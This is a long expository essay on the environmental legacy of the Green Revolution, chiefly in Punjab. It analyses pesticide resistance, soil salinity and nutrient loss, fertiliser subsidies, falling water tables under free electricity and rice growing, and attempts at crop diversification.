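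Evidence from elsewhere in India makes some effect on sprayers plausible. *A Systematic Review of Occupational Cancers in the Indian Sub-continent* (2026) covers six studies and finds that pesticide exposure was associated with 2.5 to 3 times the risk of blood and respiratory cancers. An increase that large would seriously harm people who spray for a living, but it might not show up in a whole district's cancer rate.

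Uranium in groundwater is another suspected cause of cancer in Punjab. Quami Ekta's *ਪੰਜਾਬ ਵਿੱਚ ਵਧਦਾ ਕੈਂਸਰ ਬੋਝ* (2026), a Punjabi news report, cites a 2025 study in which 73% of 91 groundwater samples exceeded the limit of 30 micrograms per litre. It also reports that the state's cancer cases rose 9%, from 39,521 in 2021 to 43,196 in 2025. Population growth and ageing would account for some of that rise.

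### Pesticide use and poisoning in 2025 and 2026

Indonesian rice farmers now apply insecticide two to four times a season, according to *Pathways to sustainable rice insect pest management* (Putri and Yamamuro, 2026). That is about as often as they did before the field schools. In FAO data, the country used about 164,000 tonnes of insecticide a year on all crops between 2014 and 2023. Thorburn put pesticide imports in 2012 at about 50,000 tonnes, so the two sources probably count different things, and neither is a reliable guide to the trend. Japan, which trained its farmers less, uses about twice as much pesticide per hectare as Indonesia.

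Planthoppers have adapted to the newer insecticides too. In 2013–14, killing planthoppers from Karawang in West Java took 108 times the normal dose of imidacloprid, one of the most widely used. Researchers have found aldrin, heptachlor and other banned insecticides in Indonesian rivers at levels above national standards. Aldrin and heptachlor can leave residues for many years, so some of the contamination may come from old spraying.

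Poisonings are harder to count than pesticide use, and recent research mostly measures exposure. *Computational insights for target prioritization and pesticide effects on intrauterine growth restriction* (2026) reviews studies that found chlorpyrifos, monocrotophos and related insecticides in the blood and urine of people in Punjab and two other Indian states. This shows that people are absorbing the chemicals, but not how many fall ill. In *Plasma pesticide residues–serum 8-OHdG among farmers/non-farmers* (2024), a study of cancer patients, monocrotophos was among the four insecticides that Indian farmers used most, as it had been in the Philippines in the 1970s. None of the farmers wore a mask, gloves, an apron or boots when spraying.

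## Salt, nutrient loss and slowing yields, from the 1980s

Damage to soil is harder to measure than a pest outbreak, partly because official figures add together problems with different causes. *Healing Soils in India* (Sahu, Juneja and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Delhi think tank ICRIER, cites an estimate that about 120 million hectares of India are degraded. Rain and wind erosion account for nearly 95 million of those hectares, and most of that erosion has little to do with dwarf wheat on the flat, irrigated plains of Punjab. The damage that came with the new crops was mainly salt, lost nutrients and a hard layer under rice fields.

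### Salt and standing water

Canals leak, and farmers flood their fields with more water than the crop uses. Without drains, the surplus sinks and raises the water table until roots run short of air. Water also rises through the soil and evaporates, leaving its salt behind. Even good canal water contains a little salt, so every irrigation adds more.

Salty soil recovers if fresh water washes the salt down and drains carry it away. Alkaline soil, which holds too much sodium, is harder to treat. Sodium makes clay particles separate and clog the pores, so water sits on the surface. Farmers therefore spread gypsum first. Its calcium replaces the sodium on the clay, the pores open, and water can wash the sodium out. Rice is a useful first crop on such land because farmers keep the field flooded anyway.

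Punjab's soils became much less alkaline. In *A 25-year record of carbon sequestration and soil properties in intensive agriculture*, Benbi and Brar (2009) found from soil tests across the state that average pH fell from 8.5 in 1981-82 to 7.7 in 2005-06, roughly a sixfold drop in alkalinity. They concluded that growing rice and wheat had reduced salt damage. John and Babu (2021), in *Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health*, write that farm chemicals raised soil pH, but they rely on an earlier review, and 25 years of measurements are better evidence for Punjab. The state average doesn't show how much of the drop came from gypsum and how much from flooding the rice. Tubewells must have helped too, since they lowered the water table as Subramaniam had intended in 1965, but farmers kept pumping after that.

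John and Babu cite a study of neighbouring Haryana that found waterlogging and salinity linked to brackish water, with the water table falling in some places and rising in others. Farmers avoid pumping brackish water onto crops, so tubewells mainly drain land that has good water beneath it. Land above brackish water needs drains and somewhere to send the salty water.

Government laboratories tested 8.9 million soil samples in 2024-25 and found that 4% were saline. The true share of saline land is probably higher, because farmers have little reason to test land that salt has already made unusable.

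### What two harvests a year remove

Every harvest removes nutrients from the field, and Punjab's farmers harvest nearly two crops a year from the same land. Nitrogen makes the crops bigger, and bigger crops take more potassium, sulphur and zinc from the soil. If farmers replace only the nitrogen, a shortage of another nutrient eventually limits the yield. Rice that lacks zinc, for example, grows stunted with brown spots, a condition called khaira disease.

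In a field trial at Ludhiana in Punjab, over 40 years of maize and wheat, crops removed 4,540 kilograms of potassium per hectare from plots that received nitrogen and phosphorus but no potassium. Other plots received the recommended potassium, 2,000 kilograms per hectare in total, but their larger crops removed 5,380.

The usual soil test did not detect this loss. On Ludhiana plots that received only nitrogen, available potassium measured 88 kilograms per hectare at the start and 89 after 40 years. This is probably because the test measures only the potassium that roots can easily reach, which clay minerals replenish from a much larger reserve. A farmer who tested the soil every year would have seen no change while the reserve shrank. In a similar trial at Coimbatore in southern India, available potassium did fall, from 810 to 493 kilograms per hectare in 43 years.

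Estimates of zinc deficiency depend heavily on the threshold used. Surveys between 1980 and 2008 found that 49% of Indian soil samples fell below 0.6 parts per million, the threshold for deficiency. In 2012-18 the share was 37%. After trials on farmers' fields, scientists raised the threshold to 0.9, which classed about half of the newer samples as deficient. The number of sulphur-deficient districts rose from about 70 in the early 1990s to nearly 300 by 2010.

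The hard layer comes from puddling, in which farmers plough flooded rice fields into mud so that the soil holds water. Over the years, this breaks up the soil's crumbs and packs a dense layer beneath the mud. Rice benefits because less water drains away, but the layer restricts the air and deep root growth that the following wheat crop needs.

### Cheap nitrogen

From 1977 the Indian government paid fertiliser makers the difference between their costs and a low fixed selling price. In August 1992 it freed the prices of phosphorus and potassium fertilisers but kept control of urea, the main nitrogen fertiliser, and cut its price. Nitrogen's share of all fertiliser rose from 63% to 69% in a year, according to *Fertiliser Use and Imbalance in India* (Chand and Pavithra, 2015). It had fallen to 59% by 2009-10. In April 2010 the government introduced a fixed subsidy for each kilogram of nutrient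 but again left urea out. By 2012-13 nitrogen's share had risen to 70%.

Both reforms were meant to make fertiliser use more balanced but made it less so, because the government exempted urea, which farmers already favoured. Sahu and colleagues attribute the 2010 exemption partly to the political sensitivity of urea prices. By 2025 the subsidy covered 80 to 85% of the cost of urea made in India, about 45% for phosphorus fertilisers and 5% for potassium. Farmers paid about ₹12 for a kilogram of nitrogen in urea and ₹51 for a kilogram of potash, the form in which potassium is sold. The two had cost about the same before 2010. Sahu and colleagues strongly promote one phosphate product, and ICRIER acknowledges industry sponsors, but these prices come from published fertiliser statistics.

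Indian officials usually judge fertilizer balance against a ratio of four parts nitrogen to two parts phosphorus and one part potassium, with phosphorus and potassium weighed as oxides.

| Nitrogen : phosphorus : potassium | Punjab | Haryana | India | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended for the crops grown, 2009-11 | 4.1 : 1.6 : 1 | 4.0 : 1.7 : 1 | 2.6 : 1.4 : 1 | Chand and Pavithra |
| Actual use, 2009-11 | 21.2 : 6.5 : 1 | 19.6 : 6.9 : 1 | 5.0 : 2.4 : 1 | Chand and Pavithra |
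| Actual use, 2023-24 | 43.7 : 10.4 : 1 | 44.3 : 12.0 : 1 | 11.8 : 4.6 : 1 | Sahu and colleagues |

The 4:2:1 norm has weak foundations. Chand and Pavithra could not trace its exact origin, but it apparently came from field trials in the 1950s, when farmers still spread manure and soils held more phosphorus and potassium. They calculated a new norm by multiplying the area under each crop by the dose that agricultural universities and institutes recommend for it. This gave 2.6:1.4:1 for India as a whole, but ratios close to 4:2:1 for Punjab and Haryana. The old norm is therefore a poor guide for most of India but a fair one for these two states, which critics cite most often.

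A ratio also doesn't measure how much fertilizer a field gets. Chand and Pavithra give the example of a field that needs 120 kilograms of nitrogen, 80 of phosphorus and 40 of potassium but gets 80, 20 and 4. Its ratio of 20:5:1 looks badly unbalanced, yet more nitrogen would still help. Twelve of the larger states were using less nitrogen than recommended. Punjab's farmers were using 45% more nitrogen and 72% less potassium than recommended, so the imbalance did matter there.

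When farmers apply very little potassium, small changes in the amount also have a large effect on the ratio of nitrogen to potassium. Punjab's farmers applied 190 kilograms of nitrogen and 3.7 of potassium per hectare in 2022-23, a ratio of 51 to 1. One more kilogram of potassium per hectare would have cut it to about 41. This may help explain why published figures vary so much. Mukherjee, in *Green revolution needs urgent mending*, gave a ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus to potassium of 37:11:1 for Haryana in 2015.

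### What each kilogram of fertiliser adds

Stone's figures in The India Forum, 8 kilograms of fertiliser per tonne of food in 1965 and 44 in 1980, could arise without any fall in returns to fertiliser, although they look like a collapse. Suppose a hectare yields 1,000 kilograms of grain without fertiliser, and each kilogram of fertiliser always adds ten. A farmer who applies 8.7 kilograms harvests 1,087, or 8 kilograms of fertiliser per tonne. One who applies 79 harvests 1,790, or 44 per tonne. The average rises because most grain in 1965 came from land that received almost no fertiliser.

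Average use can also hide a real fall in fertiliser's productivity. New wells, better seed and potassium that crops drew from the soil's own reserves all made fertiliser look more productive than it was. On the other hand, India's figures record sales, and some fertiliser never reaches a food crop. Sahu and colleagues report that a fifth to a quarter of urea goes to other uses or over the border. In 2024-25 The Tribune reported that Haryana's consumption had risen by 18% and that officials suspected diversion as well as overuse.

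The extra grain from each kilogram of fertiliser is a better measure, although the estimates differ. Shah and Vijayshankar (2022), in *Symbiosis of Water and Agricultural Transformation in India*, cite a fall from about 25 kilograms of grain in the 1960s to 6 by 2010. Sahu and colleagues cite a fall on irrigated land from 13 or 14 in the early 1970s to 2.7 by 2015. Some of this decline would have happened even on healthy soil, because each extra kilogram of fertiliser adds less grain as doses rise, as Panse and other critics pointed out in 1965. Rising national yields don't settle the matter either. *Scientific evidence of yield and productivity declines in irrigated rice systems* notes that more irrigation, fertiliser and better varieties can conceal a decline in particular places.

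### Long-term field experiments

Researchers can separate the effect of soil damage on yields from that of heavier fertiliser doses by growing the same crops on the same plots, at the same doses, for many years. In *How extensive are yield declines in long-term rice-wheat experiments in Asia?* (2002), Jagdish Ladha of IRRI and colleagues compared plots that received the recommended nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium in 33 such experiments with rice and wheat in South Asia and China.

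| Yield trend | Rice | Wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnated | 72% of experiments | 85% |
| Fell significantly | 22% | 6% |

Rice yields fell significantly at about seven sites and wheat yields at two. With this statistical test, chance alone would produce roughly one false decline in 33 experiments, so the evidence is fairly strong for rice and thin for wheat. Stagnation is ambiguous because a healthy soil that gets the same seed and fertilizer dose each year should give about the same yield. Flat yields are therefore bad news only if researchers kept switching to better varieties, though they can also hide a decline too small to detect at a single site. Tirol-Padre and Ladha (2005), in *Integrating Rice and Wheat Productivity Trends Using the Sas Mixed-Procedure and Meta-Analysis*, pointed out that earlier studies had tested each site's trend but never the overall one, and set out to combine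 the sites.

Ladha's team found that the causes varied from place to place, but potassium loss was common. In more than 90% of the experiments, the recommended dose did not replace the potassium that crops removed. Chand and Pavithra's new norm, which is based on recommended doses, may therefore still allow too little potassium. Other possible causes were falling soil carbon, nitrogen and zinc, a drop in available phosphorus, and late planting. Weaker sunlight and warmer nights were also possible causes, and no change in fertiliser would correct them.

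### Punjab's rising soil carbon

Organic carbon comes from decaying roots, straw and manure, and helps soil hold water and nutrients. Many accounts of the Green Revolution assume that intensive farming used it up. John and Babu blame farmers for not returning crop residues to the land. *Sustainable Management of Soil Carbon in a Sub-Tropical Vertisol Rice-Wheat System* (2026), a study of about 25 years of rice and wheat on clay soil, also starts from the view that intensive farming speeds up carbon loss.

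Benbi and Brar expected the same in Punjab, but found that average organic carbon in the plough layer rose from 0.29% to 0.40% of the soil between 1981-82 and 2005-06, an increase of 38%. Available phosphorus also rose by nearly half. They attribute the rise in carbon to growing grain output, since bigger crops leave more plant matter in the soil.

*Soil fertility has improved in Punjab* (The Hindu, 2014) reports that the study used more than 300,000 samples, but that experts and the state government rejected it as not in the "interests of Punjab's farm economy". That objection is political, while a scientific one would be that labs may have tested different fields in different years, which could explain part of the rise. Even so, nobody has produced a comparable statewide record that shows a fall.

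Punjab's soils improved only from very poor in carbon to poor, since Indian laboratories class anything below 0.5% as low. Changes in soil carbon elsewhere also depend on what farmers return to the land. In one Indian experiment with pearl millet and wheat, carbon in plots that received no organic matter fell from 0.45% in 1967 to 0.21% in 1992.

### What farmers can put right

The national soil tests of 2024-25 classed 48% of samples as low in organic carbon. The figure was 36% in 2015-17, but official statisticians warn against comparing the rounds because the samples came from different places. The 2024-25 tests also found 35% of samples short of zinc by the old limit. Punjab used 248 kilograms of fertiliser per hectare in 2023-24, against 140 nationally, according to Rediff Money's *Punjab Fertilizer Consumption* (2024). India's overall ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus to potassium fertiliser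 improved slightly the next year, to 10.9:4.4:1.

Excess nitrogen is the cheapest problem to correct, since farmers would save money by applying less. Very little of it stays in the soil. Only 0.04% of Punjab's soil samples were high in available nitrogen, although farmers there applied 61% more than recommended. Indian crops take up 35 to 40% of the nitrogen applied, and much of the rest escapes into the air or the groundwater. Zinc and sulphur shortages are also fairly easy to treat with fertiliser, but the government barely subsidises zinc.

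Potassium costs more. Replacing the amount crops removed each year from the untreated Ludhiana plots would cost about ₹7,000 per hectare at 2025 prices, the value of about 270 kilograms of wheat at the new support price. A farmer whose yields are holding up has little reason to spend that, even if the potassium reserve in the clay is shrinking.

Soil carbon recovers slowly in a hot climate. In five long-term Indian experiments, only about 18% of the carbon researchers added stayed in the soil, and microbes turned the rest into carbon dioxide. Reclaiming alkaline land takes gypsum and plenty of fresh water, while land over brackish groundwater also needs drains for as long as farmers irrigate it.

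Deep ploughing can break up the hard layer, but puddling the next rice crop starts to rebuild it. A lasting fix requires growing rice without puddling or growing less rice. Growing less would also slow the fall in Punjab's water table.

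## Falling water tables, from the 1970s to 2026

Punjab is a dry place to grow rice. It gets about 600 millimetres of rain a year, four-fifths of it in the monsoon, and a hectare of rice takes about 24,000 cubic metres of water, enough to cover the field 2.4 metres deep (Singh, *Water Table Behaviour in Punjab*, an analysis of the state's well records from 1973 to 2006). Before the Green Revolution, farmers mostly grew maize, millet, cotton and groundnuts in summer. Rice covered 4.8% of the cropped area in 1966-67, according to *Groundwater Irrigation-Electricity-Crop Diversification Nexus in Punjab* (Sarkar and Das, 2014). *Examining the Possibility of Agriculture Diversification amidst the Groundwater Crisis in Punjab* (Kaur, Vohra and Singh) reports that rice grew from 11% of the state's farmland in 1971-72 to 48% in 1990-91 and 76% in 2020-21.

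Much of the 2.4 metres of water sinks from the flooded fields back to the aquifer. The loss is the water that evaporates from the field and the leaves. Soil scientists at Punjab Agricultural University estimate this at 80 centimetres for rice transplanted on 10 May and 56 centimetres for rice transplanted on 20 June, after the hottest weeks. They estimate that the later crop keeps the water table steady, which is why a 2009 state law banned early planting.

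### Why farmers chose rice

Farmers in Punjab grew rice partly because the government would buy it and yields were reliable. State agencies bought 49% of the state's rice crop in 1970-71, 91% ten years later, and 92% in 2021-22. Maize and pulses also had support prices, some of which rose faster than rice's, but they had no assured buyer. In southern Punjab, where a caterpillar called the American bollworm was ruining the cotton, farmers switched to rice partly for a steady income.

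Cheap electricity is the other usual explanation, and Singh tested it with a simulation. With subsidised power at ₹50 per irrigation, a hectare of maize earned 77% as much as a hectare of rice. At the full cost of supply, ₹250, maize earned 90% as much, so ending the subsidy would have narrowed the gap without closing it. Maize overtook rice only when power was priced 50% above the cost of supply. The simulation assumed that farmers could sell maize at the price of rice, which they usually couldn't.

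Tubewells made rice possible on this scale. Canals supplied about 45% of the irrigated land in 1970-71 and 21% in 2022-23. Khambete's *From grain to groundwater* describes how farmers began replacing badly maintained public wells with their own in the 1970s. The canals were neglected too, and Sarkar found some empty on field visits. By about 2006 Punjab had 1.14 million tubewells, three-quarters of them electric.

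### From metered to free electricity

Punjab metered its first electric pumps, so farmers paid for each extra hour of pumping. In the 1970s Indian states began charging a flat monthly fee based on the pump's horsepower, because reading a meter on every new tubewell was expensive. An extra hour of pumping then cost the farmer nothing. The states meant to raise the fee regularly to cover their costs, but mostly didn't because increases were too unpopular.

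In the early 1980s a new farmers' union, the Bharatiya Kisan Union, demanded cheaper electricity and encouraged its members not to pay their bills. The state government cut connection charges in 1984 and put off collecting what farmers owed. In February 1997 a newly elected government abolished the electricity fee, then ₹50 per horsepower per month. Singh dates this free supply to 1997-2002, and the state later restored it.

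Free power also hides the falling water table from farmers, because the state pays for the extra electricity needed to raise water from greater depth. The subsidy rose from ₹2,129 per hectare of farmland in 1996-97 to ₹14,717 in 2019-20, according to Kaur and colleagues. Farmers pay only when their pumps can no longer reach the water and need replacing, and those who can't afford new pumps lose their water first.

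### What free power added

Farmers on a flat fee already paid nothing extra to pump more, so free power gave them no new reason to run existing pumps for longer. But it made electric pumps cheaper to own, especially big ones. *Free Power, Irrigation and Groundwater Depletion* (Gupta, 2021) put the saving at about ₹3,000 a year for a centrifugal pump, which sits at the surface and sucks water up, and ₹7,200 for a submersible pump, which sits in the well and pushes water up. Centrifugal pumps stop working when the water is more than about eight to ten metres down.

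Gupta compared Punjab with Haryana, a neighbouring state that grows the same crops and kept its flat fee. Using a method called difference-in-differences, Gupta subtracted the change in Haryana from the change in Punjab over the same years and attributed the remainder to the policy. The data came from two national censuses of wells, in 1993-94 and 2000-01, and from official test wells, not used for irrigation, in 1995-98 and 2002-06.

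| Average | Punjab, before | Punjab, after | Haryana, before | Haryana, after | Gupta's estimate of the extra change in Punjab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow wells per village | 76 | 85 | 92 | 58 | 40 more |
| Electric shallow wells per village | 47 | 62 | 64 | 35 | 42 more |
| Water depth in village records (metres) | 8.6 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 26.1 | 16% of the starting depth |
| Water depth in test wells (metres) | 7.7 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 0.86 metres |

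The results on wells are less clear than they look, because most of the difference of 40 wells per village comes from Haryana, which lost 34 per village while Punjab gained about nine. Gupta suggests that Haryana's wells may have failed because its water was deeper. If so, Haryana is a poor guide to what would have happened in Punjab under a flat fee. The village records of depth have a similar problem. The water fell further in Haryana in metres, and the fall was larger in Punjab only as a percentage, because the water there started much closer to the surface.

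The test wells are better evidence, since the two states started at similar depths. After allowing for differences between districts, Gupta found that the water table fell 0.86 metres more in Punjab than in Haryana. The effect was 1.44 metres where the water had been six to ten metres down, the depth at which farmers were about to need submersible pumps. The estimate also grew when Gupta left out land near the border, where Punjab's pumping can lower the water under Haryana. The two states' water tables had moved alike before 1997, and rice had spread at similar rates in both. But the margin of error on the 0.86 metres is so wide that the true effect could be close to zero.

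The result is also harder to interpret because, by Singh's dates, free power had ended by the time the second set of readings began. Those readings partly reflect the lasting effect of pumps that farmers had bought while power was free. The number of test wells with readings also fell in Punjab, from about 305 a year to 200, while in Haryana it barely changed. Nine in ten of the Punjab readings came from shallow dug wells. If the missing wells had dried up, the sample lost the places where the water had fallen furthest, and the estimate is too low.

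At face value, free power accounts for a bit over a third of the 2.4-metre fall in Punjab's test wells. The rest came from causes already in place: rice growing, a flat electricity fee that made each extra hour of pumping free, and several dry years.

### What the wells show

Punjab's agriculture department has measured the water level in observation wells every June and October since 1973. The water table rises during the monsoon and falls as farmers irrigate the winter crop, so the long-term trend depends on whether it recovers fully. Singh's averages for the rice-growing parts of the state show that it recovered almost completely at first. Majha and Doaba are the northern regions between Punjab's rivers, and Malwa is the southern region.

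| Period | Average rain (mm a year) | Fall in Majha (cm a year) | Fall in Doaba | Fall in Malwa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974-87 | 645 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| 1990-2005 | 539 | 29 | 39 | 43 |
| 1999-2005 | 430 | 61 | 83 | 87 |

A fall of seven centimetres a year is easy to miss when the water table moves by a metre between June and October. Floods also hid the trend. In 1988, when the state had 1,123 millimetres of rain, the water table rose 1.4 metres in Doaba. Even so, the water lay within ten metres of the surface in 113 of 132 blocks (subdivisions of a district) in 1973 and in only 49 in 2006.

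Less rain made the later falls in the water table worse, so Singh compared 1994 and 2005, two years with similar rainfall. Malwa had 21% more rice in 2005, and its water table rose only 16 centimetres during the monsoon, compared with 80 in 1994. Rice may not explain the whole difference, because electricity had become free in between and 2005 followed several dry years. Singh estimated that the rice area would have to shrink by about a quarter in Majha and Doaba and a third in Malwa to keep the water table steady in years of normal rain.

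In the south-west, the water table rose instead. In four blocks between Abohar and Talwandi Sabo, it went from more than 25 metres below ground in the 1970s to five or six metres by 2003. Canals irrigate that land, and farmers don't pump the groundwater because it is salty.

Observation wells measure the water table directly, but each covers only one spot, and the most important ones tend to dry up and drop out of the record. The department had set up 1,842 observation points by 2006 but never had more than 708 working at once. When a well dried up, staff chose another in the same village.

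### Weighing water from orbit

In 2002 NASA and the German space agency launched the Gravity Recovery and Climate Experiment (GRACE), a pair of satellites that follow each other around the earth. When the front one approaches a region with more mass, gravity pulls it slightly ahead, and instruments record the change in the distance between them. Repeated passes show where mass has grown or shrunk, and on land most of that change is water. A successor pair has continued the measurements since 2018.

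The satellites can't tell groundwater from other water. Researchers therefore subtract the rest, as Cao and Sen Roy (2025), in *Groundwater depletion in India*, did:

change in groundwater = change in all water − change in soil moisture − change in snow − change in surface water

The last three terms come from a computer model of the land surface, so any error in the model ends up in the groundwater figure.

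Matthew Rodell of NASA, Isabella Velicogna and James Famiglietti published the first result for north-west India in *Nature* in 2009. They estimated that Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan lost 17.7 ± 4.5 billion cubic metres of groundwater a year between August 2002 and October 2008. Rainfall was close to normal in that period, so they attributed the loss to pumping. The total loss was 109 billion cubic metres, about twice the capacity of India's largest reservoir.

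The newest estimate is much higher. *Spatially refined satellite gravimetry captures human signatures in global terrestrial water storage* (O'Neill, Rodell and Loomis, 2026) found that northern India lost 32.4 billion tonnes (cubic metres) of water a year between 2002 and 2025, or 27.5 billion excluding Himalayan glacier melt. Two other recent estimates, adjusted to the same area, are 15.3 and 18.1 billion.

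Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers process the readings. The usual method turns them into monthly maps and fits a trend to each part of the map. These maps can't separate areas smaller than about 120,000 square kilometres, more than twice the size of Punjab, so they spread a severe loss in one place over its neighbours and make it look milder. O'Neill and colleagues instead fitted a single trend to more than two decades of raw distance readings, which gave them detail down to about 12,000 square kilometres. Across 40 regions worldwide, the usual maps underestimated the trends by a third on average.

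The higher figure may be more accurate, since the new map matched trends in existing wells better than the usual one did, but there are too few wells worldwide to check it properly. The 27.5 billion still includes changes in soil moisture and surface water. The method also produces only one average for the whole period, so it can't show whether the loss has sped up or slowed down.

None of the estimates points to drought as the main cause. O'Neill and colleagues found that northern India had slightly more rain than usual over the period, and Cao and Sen Roy found that rainfall in the north-west rose in most seasons between 2002 and 2022. Cao and Sen Roy also found that groundwater in the north fell as cropland and cities expanded, but this is weaker evidence, since almost any two things that change steadily over twenty years will be correlated.

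### Punjab's water budget for 2025-26

The official figures come from a water budget that the Central Ground Water Board and the state work out jointly for each block. They estimate how much water rain, canals, ponds and irrigated fields add to the aquifer each year, and set aside about a tenth for natural outflow, such as seepage into rivers. The rest is available for pumping. The stage of groundwater extraction is yearly pumping as a percentage of that available amount. A block above 100% is over-exploited, and one between 90 and 100% is critical.

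For 2025-26, Down To Earth reports that Punjab pumped 26.32 billion cubic metres of groundwater, nearly 95% of it for irrigation. Total recharge was 19.14 billion cubic metres, and 17.29 billion was available to pump.

stage of extraction = 26.32 ÷ 17.29 × 100 = 152%

The budget gives a rough estimate of how fast the water table should fall. Pumping exceeded total recharge by 7.18 billion cubic metres. The journalist Aksheev Thakur puts the area that can take in recharge at 50,175 square kilometres, over which the excess would form a layer 14 centimetres deep. But the aquifer is mostly sand, and water drains only from the space between the grains. If that space is 15% of the volume, removing 14 centimetres of water lowers the water table by 14 ÷ 0.15, or about 95 centimetres. The fall would be nearer 120 centimetres if the water set aside for natural outflow still reaches the rivers.

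Water levels in wells have fallen more slowly than this calculation implies. In the decade to 2005, which included some very dry years, they fell by an average of 38 centimetres a year in Majha and about 59 in Doaba and Malwa. The Tribune's *Punjab tops list of India's most groundwater stressed states* reports falls of more than half a metre a year in many areas, and Khambete mentions nearly a metre in several districts. The water table has been rising in parts of the south-west, so the average fall for the whole state should be smaller than in its worst districts, and the calculation is probably too high by a third or more.

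The pore space may explain some of the gap. If it were 20% instead of 15%, the fall would be 72 centimetres. Aquifers also draw in water from rivers and neighbouring land as their level drops, which the state's budget may miss, and wells that dry up drop out of the record.

The pumping figure is the most likely source of error. Few farm wells in Punjab have meters, so officials estimate how much farmers pump. The excess is a small difference between two large estimates, and a small error in either one changes it a lot. If farmers pumped 10% less than the budget assumes, the excess would shrink by more than a third and the expected fall would be 60 centimetres, close to the fall measured in wells.

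Earlier budgets were less accurate. The 2002 budget estimated excess pumping at only 0.8 billion cubic metres, enough to lower the water table by about ten centimetres a year, when it was falling several times faster. The 2017 budget estimated total pumping at 35.78 billion cubic metres, which implies a fall of more than one and a half metres a year. Well measurements are a better guide to how fast the water table is falling, and the budget is more useful for comparing blocks.

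The Board once estimated that Punjab had 907 billion cubic metres of fresh groundwater, which would last about 125 years if extraction kept exceeding recharge by the present amount. Farmers will have trouble much sooner, because they will need deeper wells and stronger pumps as the water table falls.

### How much of the easing is real

Official figures have improved since 2023, when the Central Ground Water Board classed 117 of Punjab's 153 blocks as over-exploited. The count was 111 in 2025, according to NDTV's *Punjab's farmers dig deeper as groundwater levels keep falling*, and 110 in 2025-26. Only 20 blocks are classed as safe. The Reserve Bank of India's *State-wise Status of Ground Water Extraction in India* (2025) lists the state totals up to 2024.

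| Assessment | Available (billion cubic metres) | Pumped | Stage of extraction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 21.58 | 35.78 | 166% | Reserve Bank of India |
| 2020 | 20.59 | 33.85 | 164% | Reserve Bank of India |
| 2022 | 17.07 | 28.02 | 166% | Reserve Bank of India |
| 2023 | 16.98 | 27.80 | 164% | Reserve Bank of India |
| 2024 | 17.63 | 27.66 | 157% | Reserve Bank of India |
| 2025 | 16.80 | 26.27 | 156% | NDTV |
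| 2025-26 | 17.29 | 26.32 | 152% | Down To Earth |

Estimated pumping in Punjab fell by 5.8 billion cubic metres, or 17%, between 2020 and 2022. The estimate of available water fell by the same proportion, so the ratio of pumping to available water hardly changed. Farmers did not cut their pumping that much, since the area under rice did not shrink by nearly as much. The drop almost certainly reflects a change in how officials made the estimates. It is more than three times as large as the fall in pumping since 2022, so another change of method could easily produce the recent improvement.

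If the figures since 2023 are comparable, about three-quarters of the fall in the ratio came from less pumping and the rest from higher estimated recharge. Pumping rose slightly in the final year, so that year's fall, from 156 to 152%, came entirely from higher estimated recharge, which one wetter monsoon could produce.

The state government attributes the improvement to canal water. *Punjab groundwater crisis eases as over-exploited blocks fall from 115 to 110* (Bajwa, 2026) quotes Baltej Pannu, a spokesman for the ruling party, who said that the share of canal water in use had risen from about 21% in 2022 to more than 80%. The committee behind the assessment, led by the state's top water official, also credited canals and found that extraction had slowed in 95 blocks. The explanation is plausible, because farmers with canal water need to pump less and water leaking from canals refills the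 aquifer. But if canal use had quadrupled, pumping should have fallen by much more than 6%. Pannu also said the state had lined over 1,000 kilometres of canals with concrete. Lining gets more water to the farthest fields but reduces the leakage that refills the aquifer.

The most likely explanation is that pumping fell slightly and the recharge figure also rose, either because it was revised or because of rain. Well readings could confirm this, since the water table should now be falling more slowly in blocks that receive more canal water than in other blocks. Single-year satellite maps are too coarse to help.

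Even if all the improvement is real, pumping would have to fall by another 27% to match total recharge, and by 34% to bring the stage of extraction down to 100%. At the average pace since 2022, pumping would take about 17 years just to match recharge, and the water table would keep falling every year until then.

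## Attempts to change course, 1986 to 2026

In 1986 a committee under the agricultural economist Sardara Singh Johl advised Punjab's government to move a fifth of the state's wheat and rice land to other crops. According to Lok Sabha's *'Johal Committee' Recommendations* (1990), a minister's summary for parliament, the committee had already found that rice was lowering the water table, that puddling was changing the soil and that the two crops were using up nutrients every season. It suggested pulses, soybean, cotton, sugar cane, vegetables, fruit, timber and livestock instead. When a member asked what Punjab had done in response, the minister replied that farm advisers were promoting the recommended crops.

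A fifth of the wheat and rice land was then nearly a million hectares. In 2002 a second committee under Johl proposed moving one million hectares to other crops. Farmers instead planted more rice, increasing its area from 1.7 million hectares in 1986 to 3 million in 2018-19, according to Khanna's *Providing assured market a challenge*. In 2022 rice covered 3.13 million of the 3.59 million hectares under summer crops, or 87%, according to the journalist Vivek Gupta's *Punjab sticks to paddy amid depleting groundwater*.

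Economists call it lock-in when incomes, investments and politics have formed around a practice and made it hard to leave, even for people who agree that it does harm.

### What a farmer would lose

A farmer who switches from rice to maize gives up an assured buyer, although both crops have support prices. In 2020 the official price of maize was ₹1,850 per 100 kilograms, but farmers were selling it for ₹700 to ₹1,100, Johl said in ThePrint's *Save Punjab from desertification, move paddy-wheat to UP, Bihar, Bengal*.

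A guaranteed price for maize would not be enough to get farmers to switch from rice. Punjab's director of agriculture told Vivek Gupta that rice earned ₹45,000 to ₹50,000 an acre, while maize or pulses would earn ₹30,000 to ₹35,000 even at the support price, because their yields are low. A farmer who switched would lose about ₹15,000 an acre every year. In 2018 and 2019 the department persuaded some farmers in the most depleted districts to grow maize, but they went back to rice the next season.

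Free water adds to the difference. In 2022-23, government input subsidies came to ₹40,577 per hectare of rice, ₹19,778 for maize and ₹6,382 for pulses, according to ICRIER's *Diversification to augment farmers incomes and promote sustainable agriculture*. The subsidies rise with the water and fertiliser a crop uses, so a farmer who switches to a crop that needs less of both loses most of the subsidy.

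Farmers have also already paid for the equipment to grow wheat and rice. A submersible pump costs the same whether it waters rice or stands idle, and the same combine harvester cuts both crops. Maize or pulses may need new machines and skills. Shergill's *Wheat and Paddy Cultivation and the Question of Optimal Cropping Pattern* adds that rice is harvested in time to sow wheat, while cotton is often still standing when wheat should be sown. Debt can also tie farmers to grain. Jodhka's *Changing Modes of Agriculture in Punjab* (2022) describes how commission agents in the grain markets lent to small farmers who promised to sell their harvest through them.

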